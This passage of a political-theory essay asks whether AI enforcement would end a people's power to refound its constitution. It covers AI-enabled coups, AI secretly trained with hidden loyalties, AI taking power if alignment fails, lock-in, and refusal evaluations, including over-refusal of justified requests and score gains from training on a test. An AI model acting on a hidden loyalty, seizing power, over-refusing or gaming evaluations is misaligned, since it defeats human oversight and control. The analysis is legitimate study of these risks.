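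In September 2025 *Wired* reported that a contractor had laid off more than 200 people who rated answers from Google's AI, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Some said they had been punished for organising. According to documents the magazine saw, the contractor was also using raters' work to train a system that could do the rating automatically. Negri was right that the AI depended on these people, but it depended on each of them only for a limited time, and their work was helping to shorten that time.

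These cases differ mostly in how easily the employer could replace the workers. The writers and actors had long-established unions that covered nearly everyone a studio would want to hire. Data workers are spread over many countries and often do not know one another. Pasquinelli mentions Turkopticon, a site where workers on Amazon's platform for small online tasks can warn one another about bad clients. It helps them avoid being cheated, but a client with a poor rating can usually still find people who need the money.

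### Building alternatives with AI

AI may do more to support the other half of Negri's argument, that people can run things without owners or officials. A tenants' cooperative that could never afford a lawyer, an accountant and a surveyor can now get much of that work from a language model. This would reduce the dependence on experts through which, in Wolin's account, ordinary citizens keep losing power. Terranova mentions the "neighborhood AI" of Salvatore Iaconesi and Oriana Persico, two artists in Rome, as an early attempt at this kind of technology, but admits that nobody yet knows how to turn these experiments into a system.

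Ownership is the main obstacle. Pasquinelli notes that a few companies control the computing infrastructure that runs the largest models, and a cooperative that rents a model can lose access to it overnight. He wants alternatives to grow out of cooperative forms of work, and thinks political change must come before technical redesign. A group can already avoid some of the risk by running a freely available model on its own computers, though these models are usually less capable than the best commercial ones.

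Even a cooperative with its own AI model would have to buy food and electricity. The programmers Negri had in mind could bargain for the wages to buy them because employers wanted their work. If employers no longer wanted that work, the cooperative could still govern itself, but it would need its own land and power stations, or a legal right to a share of what other people's machines produced.

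## Whether AI enforcement would end the power to refound

A legal right to a share of what machines produce is worth little unless courts and police will enforce it against the machines' owners. If AI systems did the enforcing, that right and every other right people hold against their rulers would depend on whoever controlled those systems. Several writers have recently argued that this could end a people's capacity to refound its political order, perhaps permanently. No country has yet automated most of its enforcement, so their arguments rely on forecasts and models.

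### The closing-off argument

Peoples who replaced a political order against their rulers' wishes have usually had three advantages. Their rulers needed soldiers, police officers and officials, who could refuse orders. Their rulers also needed people to work and pay taxes. And no government could watch everyone, so its opponents could do some organising before they were strong enough to act openly. If AI removed all three advantages, people might still have the right to refound their political order, as Locke and Sieyès understood it, but no means of using it.

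The argument has six premises, and only the first three rest on things that have already happened.

| Premise | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers depend on enforcers who can refuse | Observed | Soldiers defected on a large scale in about half of successful nonviolent campaigns |
| Rulers depend on people's work and taxes | Observed, but less true of oil states | Strikes have helped to bring down governments |
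| Opponents need room to organise unseen | Partly observed | Facial recognition seems to have reduced unrest in China |
| AI can do nearly all the work of enforcers and other workers | Assumed | AI does much office work but very little physical enforcement |
| AI systems reliably obey those who control them | Assumed | Developers cannot yet guarantee this |
| Those in control stay united and never give way | Assumed | Ruling groups have often split |

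A government that no longer needs its people for one thing can still be overthrown if it needs them for another. In 1978 Iran's government needed its people less than most governments do, because it lived mainly on oil revenue rather than taxes and had a feared secret police. But it still needed workers to produce the oil and conscripts to fill the army. Oil workers went on strike that autumn, and exports almost stopped. The following February the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell.

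### Coups that need few soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar assume that AI systems will surpass human experts at work that matters for seizing power, such as strategy, weapons design and hacking, and that governments and armies will come to rely on these systems. They argue that a few people could then take over a country without persuading many others to help.

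South Korea's brief period of martial law in 2024 shows what difference replacing soldiers with machines might make. On the night of 3 December, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the legislators out. The soldiers moved slowly and mostly avoided force, and 190 legislators got into the chamber and voted against martial law. Before dawn, Yoon agreed to lift it. Machines that carried out his orders immediately might have cleared the building before the vote.

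Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a small group could acquire such a force. A head of state could insist that military AI obey him rather than the law. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to serve him, and because AI helps build later AI, the hidden loyalty could spread to systems that an army buys years afterwards. Or a few people could keep the most capable models to themselves and use them to out-plan everyone else. None of these would require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stood aside.

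Coup leaders who take the capital still have to govern. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. The unions called a general strike, senior civil servants refused to carry out his orders, the central bank denied him money, and he fled after four days. To stay in power after a similar coup today, new rulers relying on AI would need it to run the ministries, the central bank and the power stations as well as control the streets. The argument about coups therefore depends on a much stronger assumption than that AI could replace a few loyal battalions.

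### States that no longer need their people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) think people could lose their power without a coup. They assume that AI will do most of the valuable work better and more cheaply than people, and that governments and companies invest in people largely because it pays. If both are true, the powerful will have much less reason to educate people, keep them healthy or listen to them.

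Drago and Laine model their argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that live on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. They expect the change to start in companies, which would stop hiring beginners and then automate progressively more senior jobs. Tacit knowledge, which Drago discusses in the Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse* (2025), could slow this down. People use such knowledge without ever having written it down, as when a mechanic senses that an engine sounds wrong.

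Not every oil-rich country has suffered the resource curse. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its rulers shared the wealth because they had to win elections. The sultan who took power in Oman in 1970 did not have to win elections, but he faced a rebellion in the province of Dhofar. He spent oil money on schools and hospitals as well as on soldiers, at least partly because he feared revolt. AI enforcement would remove that fear, leaving elections as the only pressure on rulers to share wealth.

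Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doubt that elections would be enough. Their main premise is that institutions serve people both because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because institutions cannot run without people's work. They think the second reason may matter more, though it is easy to miss because every economy and state so far has depended on human work.

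They expect governments to give it up one sensible step at a time, without anyone having to want to rule others. AI helps a tax office make fewer mistakes, and an army without it may lose to one that has it. Each change leaves the government with fewer employees who could object to an order and less need for taxes on wages. Legislators still win elections, but they ask AI systems what the law is and how to write new laws, until voters can no longer follow what their government does. If voters try to protect their jobs, companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profit on changing the voters' minds.

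Pensioners are a difficulty for this argument. Most do no paid work and few serve as soldiers, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and care, partly because they vote in large numbers. So a group can keep political power after it stops being useful to the economy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, or that an election binds a government only because officials, judges and soldiers act on the result. The second answer seems better, and it implies that who commands the enforcers matters more than who does the work.

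Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. He argues that each change in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario reinforces the next, whereas real people would notice what was happening and organise against it. He imagines a movement of displaced workers opposing "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology. Many of the displaced would be skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, for instance, protects workers more than the United States does. His paper, *Why do we need social singularity?*, uses the term "social singularity" for an upheaval that the expectation of advanced AI could cause before the technology arrives.

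Jedlička argues convincingly that people would resist, but not that they would win. One of his examples is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, the government sent thousands of troops, and the machines stayed in use. His more useful point is that a movement that rises early, while soldiers and officials are still human, has the advantages earlier movements had. If he is right that people will react to what they expect, they may rise before those advantages are gone.

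### How long a closed order could last

Even very strong governments have eventually fallen or changed. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, but he conceded in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his case for AI making a society stable for billions of years was "pretty hand-wavy" and not properly supported.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman set out the case in detail. They assume that AGI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, that developers can make it pursue the goals they intend (alignment), and that one institution has uncontested military and economic dominance. They conclude that such an institution could keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about whether such an institution will exist.

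The institution would first have to keep an exact record of its goals. Suppose each stored copy of an instruction independently has a 1 per cent chance of corruption. A majority vote would then be wrong about 3 times in 10,000 with three copies, and about once in 100,000 with five. If the copies were kept in different places, the instruction would also survive an earthquake or a war in any one of them.

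Applying old goals to new situations is harder. Human judges do it now, and their views shift from one generation to the next. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing an AI system that understands the goals and restarting it, unchanged, whenever a hard case comes up. The institution could give several copies the facts in different orders and check whether they agreed. If some argument kept changing the copies' conclusions, the institution could stop its systems from receiving it. This would also end the process that Loughlin describes, in which people change a constitution by continuing to argue about what it means.

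Finnveden and colleagues then go through the reasons why governments have fallen or changed in the past:

- Foreign states intervened, which could not happen under a world government.
- Leaders aged and died, but AI systems would not. This may matter less than it seems, since they cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that dictators who did not age would last only about four years longer on average.
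- New technology favoured new values, as printing helped Protestantism to spread. A regime that was already dominant could survive such changes or prevent them.
- People rebelled. Some rebellions succeeded because soldiers joined them or stood aside, which loyal AI would rule out. Others succeeded against loyal forces, and a large enough difference in strength would rule those out too.

They also estimate the cost of having one AI system of roughly human ability watch each person. In 2022 the computing power cost about $10 an hour, or $87,600 a year for constant surveillance. That is about six times the world's average output per person, so no government could have paid for it. But they report that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of between six and 300 per decade. After ten years at the slow rate, each system would cost about $14,600 a year, which is still unaffordable, while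 at the fast rate it would cost under $300. They think a dominant government would need far less surveillance, because it would only have to stop people from building weapons or rival institutions.

Finnveden and colleagues are less sure about alignment than about the rest of the argument. The argument also relies heavily on the assumption of uncontested dominance, which settles in advance most of the struggles in which peoples have won. They count a feature of the world as locked in once its future has become much more predictable, so a constitution could be locked in even if everyone were free to change it but nobody ever would. They also note that a government could probably make revolution impossible and still let people change the system by voting. A people's power to refound its order would then depend entirely on that legal route staying open.

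### Why control might not hold

Rulers may not stay united, and control of AI may be divided from the start among governments, companies and branches of the armed forces. Divisions among rulers have often helped popular movements, because each side looks for allies with something to offer. In a country that still held real elections, a general or a company might court the public for its votes. If the public had no votes, labour or soldiers to give, rivals would have little reason to ask for its help. Finnveden and colleagues add that AI could help rivals make peace, because they could jointly build a system to enforce their bargain. People outside the bargain would then face a single power.

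The systems may also fail to obey. In a discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily have people keep it in check. An AI system with its own goals could use that opportunity to take power. This risk might deter a cautious general, but if the AI did take power, the public would have a ruler that needed them even less than a human ruler would. Finnveden and colleagues make a similar point about their own assumption, saying they expect AI systems to end up in charge if alignment fails and developers keep building more capable systems anyway.

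A system that refused an unlawful order and did nothing else would be far more helpful, and developers could try to build one. Protesters might also trick the machines. Google DeepMind tests robots' AI against disguised harmful requests, and its Gemini 4 Argon model resisted 99.5 per cent of them, compared with 82 per cent for an earlier model, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). This progress would make it harder for criminals to take over robots, but also harder for a crowd to talk a robot out of its orders.

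AI may also help people to organise. A movement could use it to translate between languages, summarise thousands of proposals, find weak points in a draft constitution and plan a strike across hundreds of workplaces. Nepal's young protesters chose a candidate for prime minister within days on a chat platform, and better tools could have helped them check who was voting. Nobody has measured how much such tools strengthen a movement. They would help most while rulers still needed people. Easier organisation is therefore a reason to expect more from popular movements in the next few years, but it does little to answer the closing-off argument in its final form.

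### What robots could do in late 2026

Police work is largely physical. Officers climb stairs, search flats, break up fights and handcuff people who resist. As long as machines cannot do these things, rulers need people to do them.

Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable model for turning images and instructions into movement. In a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot took metal brackets from loose bins and sorted them into the order the production line needed. It succeeded 96 per cent of the time, but, as 凤凰网 noted, Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the robot's speed. The trial also involved only objects that stay still, so it does not show whether the robot could arrest people who resist.

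Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test of general-purpose language models on ten household and industrial tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model practised a task five times and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then tried the task in ten new scenes, with different rooms and lighting. Household and industrial tasks differ greatly from police work, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that robots could replace officers.

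Progress has been fast, however. In *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, tracked five sets of tasks from January 2025. The share of tasks that the best system could complete at least 80 per cent of the time rose from 17 to 25 per cent in the year to August 2026, and to 43 per cent in the next three months. Playground projects that, at this pace, the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks in one leading test on real robots within a year, though three months is a short period from which to project a year. It also reports that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

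Forecasts about robots have a poor record. In 2005, a South Korean minister predicted that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020 (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026, *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*). The same paper reports tests of five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when answering questions in writing, but did much worse when controlling a simulated robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. One model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to bring out failures, so these are not the rates to expect in a home. Still, a government that sent such robots into a crowd could not be sure whom they would hurt.

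Whether that would stop a government depends on how much it needs the crowd's labor. By many estimates, drones were causing most of the casualties in Ukraine by 2025, though most still had human pilots. But drones cannot make arrests, and rulers who need people to return to work have a reason not to attack them with drones. Automating office and factory work would weaken that reason, so it could make enforcement easier even if robots never become able to make arrests.

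For now, physical enforcement still needs people almost everywhere, so the fourth premise remains an assumption. It became less remote during 2026.

### What the four theories predict

If all six premises came true, Locke's people would still have the right to resist, but they would have too little force to make an "appeal to heaven" worthwhile, and their rulers would have no uprising to fear. His observation that people are slow to resist would also become a serious problem. Waiting for "a long train of abuses" does little harm if people can resist as well next year as this year, but if their capacity to resist is shrinking, they may lose it before they act. Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario that is especially difficult for Locke, because it may involve only a series of reasonable purchases by elected governments, without any betrayal, so his right to prevent tyranny would have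 to cover a danger that nobody intended.

Wolin's theory predicts that democratic episodes would become rarer and smaller as police learned to stop them early. Evidence on facial recognition in China, most of it about local disputes, gives this prediction some support. But a secure government might leave small episodes alone. Finnveden and colleagues think that a regime with truly loyal AI would have little reason to censor ideas, since nobody could act on them against the regime's will. Neighbours might still campaign for clean water, and sometimes win. Much of what Wolin called democracy could survive in such a country, even if large episodes could no longer replace the constitution. Free speech and lively protest would then no longer be good evidence that people had the power to refound the state.

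On Kalyvas's theory, much would depend on who controlled the AI. His third moment works when citizens outside official channels put pressure on officials who can yield, as Congress did after the sit-ins. If the enforcement systems were controlled by legislators who could lose their seats at an election, those legislators could still yield, and popular politics might continue much as before. That makes his theory the one most compatible with AI enforcement. If a ruler who did not face elections controlled the systems, marchers could only request change. In both cases, AI would also replace the clerks and police officers who now bend a rule, delay an order or warn someone of a raid. Movements have often depended on such people in their early stages.

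Negri's theory faces the greatest difficulty, because a state that ran well without its people's participation would refute his claim that rulers depend on it. He could reply that people would still cooperate, invent and care for one another, and that their power would remain latent in these activities. But he also held that right extends only as far as power, so people who could no longer affect their government would have lost both the ability and the right to refound it. Under Locke's theory, they would at least still have been wronged.

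He might instead have looked for living labour in the machines. If AGI counts as a worker in Marx's sense, as *Inhuman Power* suggests, the state would still depend on workers who could refuse. Constituent power would survive, but people would no longer hold it.

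## How a post-AGI order might keep refounding possible

People could keep some of that power if they decided in advance which orders AI systems should refuse. But a founding and a coup can look alike to an enforcer, since both break the existing rules and the leaders of both say they are acting for the people. AI systems that enforced existing law without exception would have stopped the American founders of 1787 as well as a general attempting a coup, while systems that gave way to anyone who spoke in the people's name would have given way to Maduro in 2017.

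Human enforcers never solved this problem either, but they did not all make the same mistake at once. One regiment fired while another refused, and a movement could win over a city's police before it had won over the army. If every machine follows the same instructions, the people who draft them decide all such disputes in advance, including many they did not foresee.

### Machines that refuse unlawful orders

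*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should serve their masters loyally but refuse to break the law for them. It calls an agent without that limit an "AI henchman" and argues that the law should keep henchmen out of sensitive government posts. The political reason is that henchmen would never refuse a would-be dictator's orders, unlike soldiers and officials, who might.

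They also think that punishing officials afterwards works badly when the official is a machine. If a human prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, and this permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI system did the same thing, he might have nobody to sue, because the system is not a legal person and the state may be immune. The safeguard therefore has to work before the harm occurs.

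Developers could train models to follow ethical values rather than the law, but O'Keefe and colleagues think the law has a better claim to obedience because voters have some influence over it, most people agree on where to find it, and courts settle disputes about what it means. These are strong reasons to use law-following machines in ordinary government, and such machines might well have refused to clear South Korea's parliament in 2024. But legislatures and courts are constituted powers, and law-following machines would protect a legislature that had lawfully made itself almost impossible to remove.

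O'Keefe and colleagues see part of this problem. They write that legal systems probably need some disobedience to evolve, and they leave open how strictly the machines should comply. Scholars at a workshop on the idea in Cambridge in August 2025 had similar doubts, and discussed how people dislike perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues 2026, *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*). When the four students sat down at the Greensboro lunch counter in 1960, a policeman paced behind them and did nothing, whereas a machine told to enforce trespass law would have removed them.

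A footnote in *Law-Following AI* quotes another possibility, from the forecast *AI 2027*. Military AI could stay out of a constitutional crisis when the law is unclear and leave the matter to human soldiers. That would restore the check that human soldiers used to provide, but only if the country still had enough of them to affect the outcome.

### What the developers have written

In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models. In a passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026), Anthropic instructs Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic reasons that people who seized power illegitimately used to need the cooperation of many others, so Claude should think of itself as one of those many hands.

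The document gives three tests of legitimacy:

- Process: whether someone gains power by methods widely seen as fair, such as winning elections, or by fraud, coercion or getting round constitutional limits.
- Accountability: whether courts, elections, a free press or similar checks still apply to the power.
- Transparency: whether the person acts openly or relies on concealment.

Anthropic adds that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on what the law requires. This is an advantage over simply following the law, because a valid statute that made a ruling party impossible to remove could still fail the tests.

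The founders of 1787 would have had mixed results. They met in secret and bypassed the amendment rule, but then they published their draft, let elected conventions decide on it, and set up a government that voters could remove. Anthropic also tells Claude to treat a persuasive case for helping someone gain outsized power as a sign of manipulation. This is sensible protection against a usurper, but it would also count against an honest founder with a good argument. But a people refounding its government may not need the machines' help. It mainly needs them not to shoot, which the comparison with the soldier covers directly.

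OpenAI leaves less to the model's own judgement. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one it wants its models to "pursue autonomously". OpenAI wants them to follow a chain of command that consists of its published rules (the Model Spec) and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The current version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* on 29 October 2026, keeps the chain of command and organises the rules around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers it similar to the previous version in philosophy and practice.

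*OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes human agency, one of the five, as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This could favour people who want to refound their state, or equally their neighbours who want to keep it. A chain of command settles whom a model should obey when two groups both claim to be the government, but nobody elected the company at the top.

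The two documents may not cover the machines that would matter most. According to Abiri, Anthropic has said that the models it supplies to the US military might not be trained on the same constitution. In February 2026 the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic based its refusal on a contract. The military kept using Claude during its strikes on Iran the following month.

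### Whether models refuse in tests

Hall's *The Dictatorship Eval* is the closest experiment to a seizure of power. In March 2026 Hall gave five leading AI models 138 tasks based on historical authoritarian methods, such as tracking dissidents or spreading disinformation. He wrote each request at six levels of difficulty, from a plain demand to an innocent-looking programming request with a repressive purpose. Other AI models scored the answers out of five, and a score of four or more counted as resistance.

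Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request. Grok 4 complied with half of them and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. When the request came as a programming job, all five models complied almost every time. GPT-5.4, for example, declined to build a system for identifying protest organisers by their faces but fixed a bug in a social-credit database. The compliance with programming jobs is the most worrying result, because automated repression would consist mostly of small technical jobs, such as maintaining a list of wanted people, that can be assigned without mentioning a coup.

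Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, reports that Anthropic has since used the test to train and evaluate Claude Opus 4.8, which did better than earlier models. In a later round with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 per cent of requests and Llama 4 Maverick refused none, according to Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax*. Training on a test can raise the score more than it improves behaviour elsewhere, so Hall wants new scenarios that developers have not seen.

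*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) covers milder requests on a larger scale. The researchers gave 24 American and Chinese models 576 requests in English that involved gaining power or reducing someone else's but named no illegal method.

| What the user wanted | Share refused |
|---|---|
| To gain power at nobody's expense | 3.1% |
| To reduce another party's power without gaining any | 14.5% |
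| To take power from another party | 23.6% |
| To take power from one individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |

The models were thus more careful when more people stood to lose, but they still helped with most attempts to take power from a society. Martorell and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a preliminary check on eight models suggests that reasoning makes them less likely to refuse. They also found that the odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user was an AI agent. This could make it harder for a network of machines to carry out a coup, but it would also give a machine a reason to pose as a human.

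Models can also fail in the opposite direction. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison and Manuali, 2026) tested whether 18 model versions from seven families would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd, imposed by an illegitimate authority or open to a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 per cent of these requests. They engaged with the reason the rule might not deserve obedience in 57.5 per cent of cases, but this did not stop them from refusing.

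The prompts differed too much from PowerBench's for a direct comparison. Still, the two results together suggest that a model may help an ambitious person who stays within the rules and refuse someone with good reason to break them, which should worry anyone who wants to keep refounding possible. None of these experiments, and apparently no other published experiment, gave a model command of police or troops while two governments competed for its obedience.

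Refusal alone might not be enough. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested AI agents whose chief executive ordered them to delete messages that revealed fraud and violence. It rated an agent that refused as neutral and one that also called for help as ideal. In a coup, a machine that refused to arrest a parliament but told nobody would leave the plotters time to find another. But a machine that raises the alarm whenever it suspects a plot could also expose an honest movement that is still organising.

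### Divided control, human posts and expiry dates

Hall thinks that the head of an AI company or a powerful official can always get round a model's safeguards, so the limits on such people have to lie outside the model. Several older safeguards would fit, including the division of armed force. In *Federalist* No. 46, Madison calculated that a federal army could have at most 25,000 to 30,000 men, and that the states could oppose it with nearly half a million militiamen under local officers. AI enforcement could be divided similarly, with the legislature, the courts and regional governments each controlling different systems. Buying these systems from different developers would limit the damage from the hidden loyalties described in *AI-Enabled Coups*. But division protects people only while those who control the systems remain rivals, and they might prefer a bargain with one another to a new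 constitution.

Keeping people in some government posts would preserve their ability to refuse orders. O'Keefe and colleagues are sceptical of banning AI from government altogether, because it could improve public services, officials may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals would use it anyway. A narrower rule could reserve for people the posts where one refusal stops an order, such as those for releasing weapons, holding prisoners, counting votes and switching off AI systems. But a ruler can fill a few hundred posts with loyal officials much more easily than he can fill an army with loyal soldiers.

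Drawing some of them by lot would make this harder. In 1670 a London jury refused to convict William Penn of unlawful assembly for preaching in the street. The judge locked the jurors up without food and then fined them, but a higher court ruled that jurors could not be punished for their verdict. People who are chosen by chance, serve briefly and have that kind of protection have less reason to obey an order they think is wrong.

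A country could also give its AI enforcers authority that lapses on a fixed date, an old device for controlling armies. Since 1689 the British Parliament has had to keep renewing the law that maintains army discipline, and the American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that chips could block AI agents that lack a valid certificate. If the certificates expired too, the lapse would take effect even if officials were unwilling to obey the law.

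The country could then make renewal depend on a popular vote. Every ten years, voters would decide whether to elect a constituent assembly, and the enforcement systems would lose their certificates if the vote did not take place. A government that skipped the vote, as Oklahoma's has since 1990, would therefore lose most of its force. This would meet much of Hobbes's test, because the people could decide at a fixed time without their rulers' permission.

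The arrangement does not make the count honest. It is also dangerous in a war, because an enemy could wait for the date the certificates expire. If the law allowed a delay in emergencies, rulers would declare an emergency, as the French Convention did in 1793. It would be safer for the certificates to expire region by region than all at once.

### The convention of 1787 with automated enforcers

In 1782, Rhode Island used the unanimity rule in the Articles of Confederation to block a small import tax that Congress badly needed. If machines had been enforcing the Articles when the Philadelphia convention replaced that rule with ratification by nine states, much would have depended on their exact instructions.

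| Instruction to the machines | Who wins | On whose decision |
|---|---|---|
| Uphold the law as written | The old order | Rhode Island's legislature, for under 2% of the population |
| Obey the executive | The founders | Congress, which let the draft go forward |
| Stand aside once a fixed share of citizens has voted to refound | It depends on the share | Those who define and count the electorate |

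Machines told to uphold the Articles would probably have let the delegates meet, since Congress had endorsed a convention, and let them publish their draft. They would have intervened in 1789, when the new government started to collect taxes without Rhode Island's consent. Madison's legal reply, in *Federalist* No. 43, was that the states had broken the Articles so often that none was still bound by them. But no court had the authority to rule on that argument for the whole country, so a system designed to predict what a court would decide, as O'Keefe and colleagues consider, would have had little basis for a prediction. If it had accepted Madison's argument, it might have had to accept a similar one from South Carolina in 1860.

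The Articles of Confederation created no separate executive, so machines told to obey the executive would have taken orders from Congress and its officers. The founders would have won, because Congress sent the draft constitution to the states, though without endorsing it. Popular support would not have affected what the machines did. If the machines had instead obeyed each state's governor, the founders would have lost in New York, where Governor George Clinton opposed the constitution and could have ordered the machines to close the ratifying convention.

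The instruction to stand aside comes closest to respecting constituent power, but the result depends on whether the required share is of the votes cast or of the whole electorate. In 1913 the historian Charles Beard estimated that about 160,000 people had voted for delegates to the ratifying conventions and that some 100,000 of them, no more than a sixth of adult men, favoured the constitution. The founders would have met a requirement for a majority of the votes cast but not one for a majority of the electorate. The result could also have changed if citizens had voted directly on the constitution. New Yorkers elected 46 opponents and 19 supporters to their state's convention, which then ratified it by 30 votes to 27.

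A higher threshold does not reliably favour popular movements over ambitious leaders. About 40 per cent of Chile's electorate voted for a new constitution in 2020. Little more than a third of the electorate supported Chávez in 1999, and well over half supported Correa in 2007. A rule requiring a majority of the electorate would therefore have stopped Chile's attempt but allowed Correa's assembly.

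The stand-aside rule would also give people new ways to cheat. Rulers could strike opponents off the electoral roll, and a faction could register people who do not exist or keep holding votes until one passed. Even an honest count can leave out the people with most to lose, such as the enslaved people who made up nearly a fifth of the American population in 1790. A vote of free men would have made the machines stand aside for the founding and then return to enforce slavery. Kalyvas's participation test would rule out such an electorate, but somebody would have to apply the test before the vote.

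The most dangerous time would come after the machines withdrew. If they stopped enforcing everything, whoever had private guards or robots would control the country. The machines would therefore have to keep protecting people from violence and theft while they stopped keeping the old government in office. They would use the result of a second vote, on the finished constitution, to determine which government to recognise. Requiring this vote would also stop a leader from using one moment of popular support to claim unlimited power, though it would give the old rulers several months to interfere.

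### Who may rewrite the machines' rules

Anyone who could change these instructions single-handedly could change the constitution without amending its text. Replacing "stand aside after the vote" with "obey the president" might take one software update. In Sieyès's terms, that person would be changing the conditions on which the government is entrusted with power, which no delegate may do.

At present, AI companies decide what rules their models follow. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI says it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users may direct its models. Anthropic places itself above developers and users in Claude's order of authority. An essay published by Lawfare objects to calling such a text a "constitution", because a constitution limits rulers in order to protect the ruled, and asks who has the power to give it constitutional authority. The government's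 position in the dispute over military use was no more democratic, since voters had not been asked about autonomous weapons. Hall quotes Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military decisions. He had a point, because voters had not chosen Anthropic.

Law-following AI would move the decision to legislatures and courts, which is an improvement but could concentrate power in a new place. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one district judge could change how every AI system in the country interprets a law, and they suggest randomly chosen panels of judges. They also ask whether AI systems should accept the president's interpretation of the law, which currently binds the executive branch. If they had to, a president could avoid many of their refusals by reinterpreting the law first.

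Ordinary people can help write the rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about a thousand Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. Abiri reports that the result overlapped with Anthropic's own principles by roughly half and put more weight on impartiality. A model trained on the public's version showed less bias on nine social dimensions and performed equally well at language and reasoning tasks. Abiri complains that the company's 2026 constitution made no use of the experiment, and proposes a "Public Constitutional AI" that citizens would help to draft. An experiment with a thousand people can show that public drafting is feasible, but it doesn't give them the authority to make rules for everyone else.

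Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend, because the company will learn of mistakes and need to correct them. That seems right for most of its contents. A country could let developers and legislators revise the rules on ordinary matters but require a popular vote to change whom the enforcers obey, when they stand aside, and how the rules themselves can change. People would dispute which changes need a popular vote, since a technical correction to how machines identify a valid vote could decide who governs. Colombia has similar disputes over the line between amending and replacing its constitution.

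Voters would also need a way to know which rules the machines follow. Otherwise they could approve one text and live under systems trained on another. Users of Claude are in that position if the army's version has different rules. Inspectors who answer to neither the government nor the developer could test the systems in service, including the military ones, and publish what they found. Armies would object, sometimes correctly, that this helps their enemies.
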